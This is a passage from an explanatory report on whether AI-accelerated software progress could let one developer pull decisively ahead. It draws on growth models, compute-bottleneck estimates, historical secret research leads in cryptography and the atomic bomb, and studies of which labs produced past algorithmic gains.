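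Forethought cited Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4 for image recognition, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI's central estimates for other fields ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic problem. Forethought raised these figures because they omit improvements made after the main training run and abilities that earlier AI lacked. It then lowered them because the historical gains came while computing power was growing. Its best guess for a period with constant hardware was about 0.5 to 2.

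Davidson and colleagues cite a similar estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, and give the software feedback loop about a 50% chance of accelerating by itself. The evidence therefore doesn't settle whether the capability gap would shrink or widen if the time lead stayed constant. Even at 1.2, a small isolated team would need an enormous gap to outgrow the rest of the world.

These estimates also treat research as a single quantity. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that this is a mistake. If only the total amount mattered, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli splits research into tasks. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of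 computing power. Progress keeps accelerating only if both improve fast enough. If capability lags, the tasks that only people can do slow down the rest. If efficiency lags, the lab has to spread its chips over more and more tasks.

Capability and efficiency each have their own r, and both have to exceed 1. Using recent trends, Tadepalli estimates an r of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 (range 0.45 to 2.52) for efficiency. Progress accelerated in 49% of the simulations. In the simple growth equation, an r of 1.07 makes each doubling take only about 4% less time than the one before, so with a three-month time lead, the gap would widen, but slowly at first.

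Tadepalli's model is more favourable to a small team with a more capable AI. Suppose the rest of the world has nine times the team's staff, and its AI leaves 20% of research tasks to people. With the paper's figures, the team could out-produce the rest of the world if the team's AI left only 8% of tasks to people. This result requires both sides to have practically unlimited computing power to run their AI, and the model leaves out the computing power that experiments need.

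In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) asked whether AI already speeds up AI research enough to sustain acceleration without more staff or chips. They calculated that this would require each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate the gain per point at 9% for the period since coding agents appeared, based on how much AI engineers say the tools help them, and they think it has been rising.

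The 9% figure also suggests that a small lead in model quality adds little to research productivity. At 9% a point, the two-point lead that OpenAI had over Anthropic in September 2026 would make its researchers about 19% more productive than Anthropic's, if each company used its own public model. A ninefold boost would take a lead of about 25 points. The calculation could understate the difference if one company has a much better unreleased model.

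### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and a team can't get more chips just by improving its software. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, looked at how easily labs can replace computing power with human or AI research labour. If this is easy, progress accelerates whenever r is above 1, as in the simple equation. If computing power always accounts for half of the research effort, r has to be above 2 for progress to accelerate.

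If labour is a poor replacement for computing power, a lab with a fixed stock of chips eventually gains little from adding AI researchers. Progress could then keep accelerating only if improvements got easier to find as software got better. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because in such a world human researchers could have set off an intelligence explosion without help from AI.

One study estimated how easily computing and researchers can replace each other, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. If labs responded by using far more computing per employee, this suggests that one can replace the other. The estimate was 2.58, on a scale where anything above 1 means fairly easy replacement.

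But the models that labs were trying to improve also grew, so a realistic experiment needed more computing power. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments close to the size of the best models, instead of raw computing power, the estimate fell to −0.10. Their theory rules out negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

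The data are too weak to choose between these answers. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing at most labs, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of large experiments a lab could run never changed. They warn that this could make the lower estimate badly wrong.

Forethought gives several reasons to expect labs to get around a shortage of chips. More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. Small experiments can also predict the results of large ones, as when OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. AI researchers could also choose experiments more carefully and stop them as soon as the result is clear.

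Whitfill and Wu's estimate is lower because they assume a lab uses each efficiency gain to build a more powerful model. The experiments needed to improve that model grow too, so the lab can run no more of them than before. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether AI researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. If they can't, a team with a tenth of the world's chips won't get a ninefold boost from having better AI.

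Training time is another limit. If a new top model takes about three months to train, a three-month lead may amount to only one generation of AI. Forethought replies that labs could use part of each efficiency gain to train faster. After a 30-fold gain, for example, a lab could cut training time to a third and still have ten times as much effective compute for the new model.

### Rivals with small budgets

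The mathematical models so far mostly compare teams with fixed computing power, but the leading companies have been spending more on it every year. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares these companies' AI models with "meek" models, whose developers never increase their budgets. The meek models still improve, because chips get cheaper and everyone benefits from better algorithms. In 2025, some of the same researchers argued that the difference in performance would eventually shrink, because a model's prediction error can fall only so far. The best models would run out of room to improve, and the meek ones would approach the same limit later.

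The newer paper shows that the result depends on how one measures performance. The gap always closes in the long run on a measure with a maximum, such as the percentage of questions a model gets right, but it usually persists on a measure without one.

Suppose a leader uses 90 times as much effective compute as a follower, which by the paper's estimate roughly halves the error rate. When the follower gets 80% of questions right, the leader gets 90%, but by the time the follower reaches 98%, the leader is at 99% and the difference hardly matters. On multi-step tasks, however, a model that makes half as many errors per step can complete tasks about twice as long, and this advantage doesn't shrink as both models improve.

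How long a leader keeps its advantage in AI research depends largely on which measure is closer to what labs need. If a lab mainly needs AI to run routine experiments correctly, a follower's AI will soon be good enough. But if longer and harder projects keep producing better ideas, the leader's AI stays more useful.

The framework also assumes that all developers share the same progress in algorithms, but a team with a decisive advantage would keep much of its own secret. Fogelson and colleagues argue that any lasting shared progress would still close the gap on a measure with a maximum. But the gap can first widen for a long time, and a leader could use that time to get further ahead on measures without a maximum.

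### What happens after a temporary lead

Anyone writing a scenario has to choose how long a lead to assume. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, puts a fictional company, OpenBrain, three to nine months ahead of its competitors. If software capability doubles every six months, that lead is a gap of 1.4 to 2.8 times. If it doubles every month, the gap is 8 to 512 times. The lead is a premise of the story, so the scenario isn't evidence that a real company would have one.

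*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, models what could happen after such a lead ends. It covers dominance of the whole economy, but the model also includes how better AI contributes to further AI progress. For between three months and two years, one of two competing economies has a head start in AI technology, hardware and everyday use of AI. The head start then fades. Better AI, data from its use and investment in chips can widen the gap again, while imitation narrows it.

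Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with settings drawn from wide ranges. In about a fifth of them, the feedback was weak enough for the gap to close in the long run. In about half, the leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years. The length of the head start had little effect on whether the gap closed, which in this kind of model depends on the strength of the feedback. A longer head start mainly made the gap larger. When investment adjusted quickly, the share of runs that reached a 100-fold income gap rose from 46% with a three-month head start to 62% with a two-year one.

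These percentages reflect the chosen ranges and aren't forecasts. One setting determines whether a technology gap shrinks through imitation or reinforces itself. Sytsma drew its value uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, and the gap reinforces itself at any value above zero, so more than 60% of the runs should have started that way. Those runs produced 96% of the 100-fold income differences.

To set the top of that range, Sytsma started from Forethought's six-month doubling time and supposed that AI would make software progress four times as fast. Sytsma then assumed that half of this progress would matter for the wider economy and that a quarter of the speed-up would stay with the leader despite imitation. Because the leader's share is an input, the model can't be used to estimate it. Sytsma also assumed that imitation doesn't get stronger as the gap grows, and notes that if it did, fewer leads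 would grow without limit, and some that do so in the model would level off at a very large size.

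## Historical cases of one team ahead of its field

Sytsma had to assume how much of its extra progress a leader keeps. Past cases give some idea of how long real teams have kept a research lead. Some of the cases with the most reliable dates come from cryptography, where government and company researchers made discoveries in secret that academics later made in public.

### Public-key cryptography

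Two people who wanted to exchange coded messages used to have to share a secret key beforehand. In public-key cryptography, the receiver publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps secret a second key that decrypts it. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in 1976, along with a way for two people to agree on a secret over a line that others can listen to. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman soon followed with RSA, a practical method whose security depends on how hard it is to find the two prime numbers whose product is a given very large number.

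Three cryptographers at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, developed the main ideas of public-key cryptography before researchers outside the agency did. James Ellis argued in an internal report of January 1970 that encryption without a shared secret was possible. Schneier calls his scheme "thoroughly impractical" in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, but it proved the point. Clifford Cocks described what was essentially RSA in November 1973, and in 1974 Malcolm Williamson found a method much like Diffie and Hellman's. Williamson's paper, *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field*, lists the two earlier reports with their dates. GCHQ was therefore about six years ahead on the basic idea, four on RSA and two on the Diffie–Hellman method.

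GCHQ kept this research from the public until 1997, according to the US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. The secrecy worked, since Diffie and Hellman knew nothing of the British research, but GCHQ still lost its lead. It also did little with its head start. In December 1977 Ellis wrote that the agency was now considering possible applications of the method, but academics had already announced RSA publicly.

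### Differential cryptanalysis

A longer lead began at IBM, where a team developed a cipher called the Data Encryption Standard, or DES, around 1974. The US government adopted it as a national standard in 1977. DES scrambles a message in repeated rounds, using substitution tables called S-boxes. In differential cryptanalysis, an attacker gets the cipher to encrypt pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then works out the key from how the encrypted versions differ.

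Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, two academics in Israel, published the attack, differential cryptanalysis, in a journal in January 1991. Their book *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* reports that shortly before it went to press, the IBM designer Don Coppersmith revealed that his team had known about the attack in 1974. The team's lead had lasted about sixteen years. It had also used its knowledge to protect DES. Coppersmith's *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* describes safeguards that force an attacker to obtain more than a million gigabytes of chosen text.

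Coppersmith, quoted in Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*, said the designers stayed silent because they decided, after discussions with the US National Security Agency (NSA), that explaining their choices would reveal the technique and weaken America's "competitive advantage" in cryptography. DES was public, so anyone could examine the S-boxes, yet nobody outside published the reason for their design until Biham and Shamir had found the attack themselves. A company can evidently sell a product for years without revealing the reasoning behind it. AI developers are in a weaker position, because a rival can train on a model's outputs without understanding how the model was built.

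Each of these was a lead in one technique. IBM and the NSA could have been sixteen years ahead on differential cryptanalysis while having a much smaller lead in cryptography as a whole, and GCHQ's researchers could have been behind on problems other than the one where they led. A decisive advantage at improving AI software would have to cover most of what makes AI better, because a rival who lacks one technique can make progress with others.

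We also know only about the secret leads that somebody eventually disclosed. Shamir challenged Coppersmith to say that he had found no stronger attack on DES since 1974, and Coppersmith chose not to answer. The longest leads in cryptography may still be secret, in which case the known ones would be shorter than is typical. But people remember the GCHQ and IBM cases because those leads were so long, and they forget leads of a few weeks, which would make the known ones longer than is typical.

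### AlphaFold

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was much more open about AlphaFold, a series of AI systems that predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Every two years, research groups compete in a contest called CASP to predict protein shapes that the organisers haven't yet published. AlphaFold 2 won in November 2020 by a wide margin, with a median score of about 92 out of 100.

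DeepMind outlined its approach at the contest's conference. David Baker's group at the University of Washington used what it learned there to build RoseTTAFold, which came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy. Both teams published on July 15, 2021, less than eight months after the contest, and DeepMind released its code the same day. By the next contest, in 2022, the leading entrants were building on AlphaFold 2. A group centred on Columbia University trained its own version, OpenFold, from scratch and matched AlphaFold 2's accuracy.

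AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins bind to DNA and drug molecules, was less open at first. In May 2024 DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs described the method in a paper but held back the code. Scientists could run a limited number of predictions a day on a website. Many researchers protested. The start-up Chai Discovery released a comparable system in September, and a team at MIT released another, Boltz-1, in November. DeepMind published AlphaFold 3's code that month and offered the trained model to academics.

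The followers took four to six months from publication, or about a year counting from October 2023, when DeepMind first announced results from an early version. They were working from a detailed description, so these delays measure how long it takes to rebuild a known design with public data, not how long the followers would have needed if DeepMind had said nothing. The systems also took far less computing power to train than a leading language model does, so a university group could afford to train one.

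AlphaFold came closer than the encryption methods to improving itself. DeepMind used an early version's predictions as extra training data for AlphaFold 2, and AlphaFold 2's predictions as training data for AlphaFold 3. But AlphaFold couldn't propose a better design or write the code for one. After DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, other teams could generate the same kind of training data.

### The atomic bomb

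During the Second World War, the United States probably did more research on the atomic bomb than the rest of the world combined. The Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people at its peak in June 1944, according to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord 2022), and between 6,000 and 10,000 scientists worked on the bomb across the country. Japan's programme had about 100 researchers, and the Soviet programme had about 20 scientists in 1943.

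The early ideas had been much more evenly spread. After the news of nuclear fission broke in January 1939, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each realised within about a week that fission might set off a chain reaction. Britain then took the lead in theory. A uranium bomb needs fast neutrons, because with slow ones the uranium would blow apart before most of it had reacted. American scientists missed this for two years, until the British told them. But the United States had far more money and industry. Once its government committed itself in 1942, it spent more than a hundred times as much in three years as in the previous three, and the Americans took the lead.

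Their secrecy had mixed results. The physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Fermi not to publish his finding that graphite works well for slowing neutrons in a reactor. German scientists had measured graphite wrongly and never discovered their mistake, so they had to rely on heavy water, which was very scarce. But Soviet physicists had published the correct answer in an American journal in 1940, which the Germans seem to have missed.

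The silence also alerted Soviet scientists. In 1940 they noticed that the names of prominent physicists were disappearing from the journals, and concluded that the Americans must be working on a bomb. Soviet spies found out much more, and in 1943 they reported that the Americans and British were building reactors that ran on natural uranium. Soviet physicists had calculated that this couldn't work, because they had considered only a uniform mixture of uranium and graphite or heavy water. Once they knew that others were doing it, they looked again and almost immediately found the right arrangement, with lumps of uranium spaced out in a lattice.

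Even a correction could help the Soviet Union. In August 1945 the US government published the Smyth Report, an official account of the Manhattan Project that left out some key details. The first printing accidentally included a sentence about reactor poisoning, in which by-products of the reaction absorb neutrons and can shut the reactor down. Censors removed the sentence from the second printing, but Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and noticed the deletion.

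The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, 49 months after the first American test. Much of that time probably went into mines and factories, since construction made up about two thirds of the cost of the American programme and scientific work only about 8%. The head of the Soviet programme said uranium captured in Germany had brought forward his first plutonium reactor by about a year. A rival that stole a leading lab's AI software and already had enough chips would not have to build anything comparable before using the software.

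The American lead in nuclear weapons also differed from a lead in AI because a finished bomb, unlike AI software, can't help anyone design the next one. The United States and the Soviet Union both had to keep paying scientists for each further improvement, and a better bomb didn't make either side's scientists several times as productive.

### Bostrom's technology races

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used six Cold War technology races, including the race to build the atomic bomb, to estimate how far a leading AI project might be ahead of the next one. His table lists the years in which countries acquired each technology, and he calculated the rough gap between the first country and the second.

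| Technology | First | Second | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 |
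| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 |

Bostrom concluded that lags of a few months to a few years are typical of strategically important technologies. In AI, lags across that range could produce very different capability gaps. If AI software doubled in efficiency every six months, a one-month lead would produce a gap of 12%, while a 60-month lead would produce a gap of about 1,000 times.

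Some of the dates depend on what one counts. The Soviet Union tested a fusion device in 1953, but the 36-month gap fits its more powerful two-stage bomb of 1955. The table puts the United States first with intercontinental missiles, but Katja Grace's *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) credits the Soviet Union with the first successful test, in August 1957. Dates are even harder to settle for software. Bostrom noted that developers usually release it in instalments and that competing programs often do different things, so it is hard to say when one has caught up with another.

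The choice of cases matters more, because all six are technologies that both superpowers badly wanted and eventually got, with help from spies and state budgets. The United States landed people on the Moon in 1969, but no other country has done so since, so there is no gap to list in a table. In Bostrom's older examples, the lead lasted far longer. China kept its monopoly on silk for over two thousand years, with the death penalty for anyone who gave away the method, though he thought knowledge had come to spread much faster since then.

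He also argued that some delay would remain even if a follower could watch the leader closely, because a rival that has built everything around another approach may need many months to switch if the leader's turns out to work better. A reader in the online discussion that Grace led objected that a rival with access to the leader's code could just run it. That objection holds for stolen software, but a rival that has only heard about the method would still have to rebuild its own system to use it.

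### How soon rivals learn and imitate

Famous races may be unusual, but there is also data on ordinary companies. The economist Edwin Mansfield (1985) surveyed 100 American firms on how quickly information leaked to their competitors. Rivals typically knew about a firm's decision to develop something within 12 to 18 months, and knew the details of how a new product or process worked within about a year, even though the firms had patents, trade secrets and lawyers.

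Rivals that find out about a new product still need time and money to copy it. In an earlier study, *Imitation Costs and Patents* (1981), Mansfield and two colleagues examined 48 new products from the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. On average, copying a product cost about 65% as much as developing the original and took about 70% as long.

Suppose a leader releases a new generation every twelve months, and a follower can start copying each one only when it is released. At Mansfield's average, the follower finishes each copy a little over eight months later, so it stays that far behind in time. The time lead would grow only if the leader's generations became harder to copy, and would shrink only if the follower got leaks before the release or had some ideas of its own.

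*How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* found longer delays by looking at which scientific papers firms and universities cite. The most common lag between firms was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. Between universities, where researchers want others to read their work, it was about three years. A citation appears only after the citing researchers have done some research and published it, so these lags include much more than the time taken to hear about a finding. AI research also moves faster than the research studied, since AI researchers post papers online and can test many ideas within days.

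### Independent discovery

GCHQ and IBM each lost a lead to people who had never heard of their work. The sociologist Robert Merton thought such independent discovery was normal. A list from 1922 already had some 150 discoveries that two or more scientists had made independently, including calculus, which Newton and Leibniz each developed. According to *Classics in Historiography of Science*, Merton called these "multiples" and argued in 1961 that discoveries made only once are the ones that need a special explanation. If he was right, no team can stay ahead for long just by keeping its discoveries secret.

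Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, argued that a discovery becomes nearly inevitable only once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough people are working on the problem. We usually know who succeeded but not how many tried, so we can't say how many are enough. He warned that if funders decide duplication is wasteful and back a single group, the discovery may stop being inevitable. He also thought a scientific genius makes discoveries that many lesser scientists would eventually have made between them. So one exceptional team, or one exceptional AI, could get well ahead for a while.

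Lists of multiples can't show how common they are, because nobody lists the discoveries that only one person made. When researchers count them systematically, they find far fewer than Merton's argument suggests. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, reviews several attempts:

- In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63% said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once in their career. But only 1.2% said it had happened on their current project, which implies a risk of about 2.5% over a whole project.
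- In structural biology, where scientists deposit nearly every finished protein model in a shared database before publication, 2.9% of proteins from 1999 to 2017 had more than one team working on them independently.
- Among US patents, disputes over who invented something first affected only about 0.02% of successful applications.

Clancy calculates from the first two figures that if a discoverer drops an idea and somebody else has a 2–3% chance of publishing it each year, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody does so within twenty years. At that rate, a secret discovery of average importance could easily stay secret for decades.

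Important discoveries are more likely to be duplicated, because more people look for them. In the structural biology data, the most popular group of related proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. If an idea has a 10% chance of being rediscovered each year, the chance that nobody else finds it for twenty years falls to 12%. Clancy concludes that researchers often duplicate the most important ideas but rarely the details. An AI lab should therefore expect rivals to find its big ideas on their own, if the field can tell in advance that they would be valuable. It could keep its smaller tricks to itself for much longer, and together these might be worth a great deal.

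A lab that never finds the leader's tricks may still find others that are just as useful. Something like this happened in mathematics during the Cold War, when Soviet and American researchers worked in partial isolation. The Soviet Union was far ahead in some subfields, including the parts of probability theory that Andrey Kolmogorov developed from the 1930s, and symplectic topology, a branch of geometry that his student Vladimir Arnold founded. After the Iron Curtain fell, a Soviet colleague helped the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis with a problem that had stumped him for twenty years and that nobody he had asked in America could solve. Yet neither country was decades ahead in mathematics as a whole, and American mathematicians' output and citations changed little once they could read the Soviet work.

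### Sudden jumps

A team could also get ahead by making one very large advance before anyone can react. *Discontinuous progress investigation*, by the research group AI Impacts, looked for jumps like this in 38 trends, such as the height of buildings and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. It found ten events that each brought at least a hundred years' worth of progress at the earlier rate and were clearly out of line with the past trend.

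Nuclear weapons were one of the large jumps Grace found. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful. The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful. But Grace found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar, because the first bombs were so expensive. Across all the trends, large robust jumps had about a 0.1% chance of happening in any given year, but they accounted for 14% of total progress.

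Those rates are probably too high for technology in general, because people had suggested many of the trends to AI Impacts as likely examples. About a third of the trends had at least one large robust jump. *A prior for technological discontinuities* started from a broader list of technologies, put the figure at about 4 in 50, and suggested that even this might be too high. Jumps were also much more common in single product features, such as a ship's size, than in other measures. The SS *Great Eastern* of 1858 was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, and its owners lost money on it for years.

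The two AI trends in the study were fairly smooth. Progress in computer chess was so regular that a result four years ahead of the trend stood out, and AlexNet was only a few years ahead of a short trend in image recognition. Both trends ended before AI could do much AI research, so they are weak evidence of what will happen once it can.

A technology can also jump ahead without putting one team far in front. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic in 1919, they went about four times as fast as the best passenger ships. But aircraft had been improving for years before they had the range to make the crossing, and several other crews were preparing to compete for the same prize.

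Sometimes the team that starts a jump doesn't finish it. In 1986 two IBM researchers in Zurich reported a new kind of superconductor, a material that carries electricity without resistance when it is cold enough. Theorists had thought superconductivity was impossible at more than about 30 degrees Celsius above absolute zero, and IBM's material worked at roughly that temperature. Early the next year, physicists at universities in Texas and Alabama found a related material that worked at more than 90 degrees above absolute zero. AI Impacts' list includes their material rather than IBM's.

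## Statistical studies of who produced past AI software progress

Language models are another case in which one team made an advance and others built on it. Researchers at Google introduced the Transformer in 2017, and OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT. Studies of many models give a broader picture of which companies came up with the ideas behind AI software progress and how much of the benefit they kept. For these studies, researchers first have to separate the gains due to better software from those due to more computing power.

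### How researchers measure software progress

Researchers need each model's test score, release date and training compute. Scores rise fairly regularly with compute, so researchers can estimate how much less compute a later developer needs to reach the same score. If a 2023 model matches a 2020 model with an eighth of the compute, software has become eight times as efficient in three years, or twice as efficient each year.

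*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses a simple version of this method:

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability rises as compute grows, and b is the quality of the software. The researchers estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models in each generation differ in size but share training methods. The average k was 0.168. Among the best models of each period, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, and e^1.77 is about 6, so the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year.

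The result depends heavily on k. The gain is fourfold a year with the value from Llama 2 and twentyfold with the value from Llama 3.1. The full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold.

Until recently, the standard estimate came from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). They compared how well 231 models from 2012 to 2023 predicted the next word in Wikipedia articles and other standard texts. The compute needed for a given level of accuracy halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a little under a threefold reduction each year, or about 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023. Developers also increased their training compute about a million-fold in those years. Ho and colleagues attributed 60–95% of the improvement to larger training runs and 5–40% to better algorithms.

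The equation behind the standard estimate treats all labs as having equally good software in any given year. Whitfill (2025) pointed out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this rules out the possibility that Anthropic has better algorithms than xAI. We therefore can't use this estimate to determine whether one company is ahead.

The same assumption can also distort the estimated overall rate. If the labs with the best algorithms also use the most data, the equation attributes some of the algorithms' effect to the data and underestimates software progress. If labs with good algorithms feel less need to collect more data, it overestimates progress. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45% a year could produce an estimate of 16.5% or 93%, depending on the correlation between algorithm quality and dataset size.

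Some evidence suggests that the standard estimate is too high. In controlled experiments, extra data improved models much more than in the equation fitted by Ho and colleagues. Taken at face value, this difference means they overstated the growth rate about ninefold, so a threefold gain each year would shrink to about 13%. Whitfill calls this a first pass, because the experiments and the historical data could differ for many other reasons.

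Newer estimates have mostly matched or exceeded the old one. Epoch AI lists four for the main phase of training, with central values from threefold to sixteenfold a year. All four rely on models that companies happened to build, so they could share the bias Whitfill described.

The disagreement matters a lot for predictions because the results of Tadepalli's simulations depended strongly on how fast software efficiency had been improving. Only about half of the simulations produced a self-sustaining acceleration, and the share ranged from zero in the fifth with the slowest improvement to 85% in the fifth with the fastest.

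### Which companies the ideas came from

In *Who is leading in AI?*, Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023) traced innovations listed in a survey of large language models to the organisations that first published them. They looked for the earliest paper to introduce each innovation, then checked which of the ten largest publicly documented language models used it, as of June 2023.

The final list had 26 innovations that came at least partly from a company and were used by at least one of the ten models. They include the Transformer, ways of keeping track of word order, and training methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which steers a model towards answers that people prefer.

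Google, excluding its sister lab DeepMind, originated 14 of the 26 innovations (54%), OpenAI five (19%) and Meta three (12%). Google's innovations appeared 55 times across the ten models, OpenAI's 19 times and Meta's 13 times. An average innovation from any of the three companies was therefore used in about four of the ten models, and Google led because it had more innovations in use.

Most of that use was outside Google. Only one of the ten models, PaLM, came from Google's labs, and it accounts for at most 14 of the 55 uses. The other 41 or more were in models from other developers, including DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese companies Baidu and Huawei. Google's ideas also did not keep it ahead in training compute. By 2023 OpenAI had trained GPT-4 with about three times as much compute as Google used for PaLM 2, according to the estimates Cottier and colleagues used.

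These counts are rough, and they describe a period when companies published much of their work. The researchers acknowledged that their choice of innovations was partly arbitrary. If they had left out one item, the practice of showing a model examples in its instructions, OpenAI and Meta would have swapped places. They excluded useful techniques that came only from academics, and others whose origin they couldn't determine.

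More importantly, the method misses unpublished ideas. Cottier and colleagues had to exclude GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM 2 because too little was public about how OpenAI and Google had built them. A similar count for today's leading models would probably miss much more.

### How much each idea contributed

Counting innovations gives the Transformer the same weight as a small change in how a model tracks word order. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, instead weighs innovations by how much compute they save. The researchers started with a small modern Transformer, swapped one part at a time for an older version, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to predict text equally well. Most of the newer parts had each improved training efficiency by less than a factor of two.

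The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them together suggested that a modern Transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as the kind of model that came before it, but a direct comparison found it was only 7.9 times as efficient. After the researchers added other researchers' estimates for changes they hadn't tested, such as better data, the total was still only about 76-fold. The standard estimate for roughly the same period was 22,000-fold, nearly 300 times as much.

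Gundlach and colleagues trained models of different sizes and found a likely explanation, which is that the Transformer's advantage over an earlier design, the LSTM, was larger in larger training runs. Many language models before the Transformer were LSTMs, which read text one word at a time and keep information about earlier words in a fixed-size memory. A Transformer can look back at all the earlier words directly.

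This gap grows as developers train larger models, even if nobody invents anything new. As a simplified example, suppose each step of improvement takes ten times as much compute with a Transformer and twenty times as much with an LSTM. If the two designs start level, the Transformer is twice as efficient after one step, four times as efficient after two, and 32 times as efficient after five.

The study found one other idea that saved more compute in larger training runs. In 2020 OpenAI researchers had advised developers to put most of any extra compute into making their models bigger. In 2022 DeepMind found that developers should instead increase model size and the amount of training text in equal proportion. Its demonstration model, Chinchilla, outperformed DeepMind's earlier model Gopher with the same compute, a quarter of the parameters and more than four times as much text. The earlier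 advice came from small training runs and worked well enough there, but it wasted more and more compute as runs grew.

The researchers then extended these trends to the size of notable training runs in 2023. Because the gains multiply, the table shows each gain's share on a logarithmic scale.

| Change | Efficiency gain at 2023 compute levels | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers | 352 times | 72% |
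| From OpenAI's advice on model size to DeepMind's | 3.7 times | 16% |
| All other changes included | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 times | 100% |

Ho and colleagues had reached a very different estimate of the Transformer's gain, about sevenfold, or 20% of all progress in algorithms. But in their equation, the Transformer had nearly the same advantage in small and large training runs. If its advantage actually grew as developers trained larger models, they would have counted that growth as general progress over time.

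The 72% is far from certain. It relies on extrapolation from very small models and covers only the changes on the researchers' list. A well-tuned large LSTM might also do better than the trend suggests, because people have spent years finding the best settings for large Transformers and hardly anyone has done the same for large LSTMs. When the researchers varied the measured difference between the two designs by 25% in either direction, the two largest changes still made up most of the total.

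If they are right, the apparent rate of software progress depends on the baseline design. Suppose a company trains a larger version of the same modern design each year. Its software seems to become about 63% more efficient every year when compared with an LSTM, but doesn't improve at all when compared with an ordinary Transformer.

More chips may help a company recognise a good idea. An innovation that helps mainly in large training runs can look unimpressive in a small test, so a lab with only enough chips for small tests may discard it. Small tests can also make an idea look better than it is. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who worked on training GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale" and then disappoint in larger runs.

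### The role of better data

Gundlach and colleagues didn't run experiments on training data, which may have contributed a great deal since the Transformer arrived. If efficiency rose tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Epoch AI doubts that better algorithms alone could explain this, because the two models are fairly similar in design. It thinks much of the gain came from developers filtering their data more carefully and using other models to write some of it.

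Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tried to separate the effect of better models from the effect of better data. For the model, they replaced GPT-2 with OLMo-2, a recent open model with a better design and training method. For the data, they replaced OpenWebText, a collection of web pages similar to GPT-2's training data, with UltraFineWeb, a larger, much more carefully filtered collection from 2025. They found that most of the improvement came from the data, but warned that it would be naive to conclude that work on model design hardly mattered in those years.

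This is consistent with the 72% for the Transformer, because Patel and Han's comparison starts with GPT-2, which already used that design, and so leaves out the largest change in design. Since GPT-2, many smaller improvements in data may have mattered more than any single idea.

Data can be easier to keep secret than a model's design. A company can describe its model in detail without releasing its training text or the tools used to select it. But UltraFineWeb and OLMo-2 are both open, so outsiders have been able to use at least some of the progress on data too.

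### Hanson's test using citations

A central question in the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky was whether progress comes from a few big ideas or many small ones. Hanson proposed a way to check in 2018, in a blog post titled *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*. He wrote that the main reason he could see for expecting one team to jump far ahead was that AI progress might be unusually "lumpy", arriving in fewer and larger pieces than progress elsewhere.

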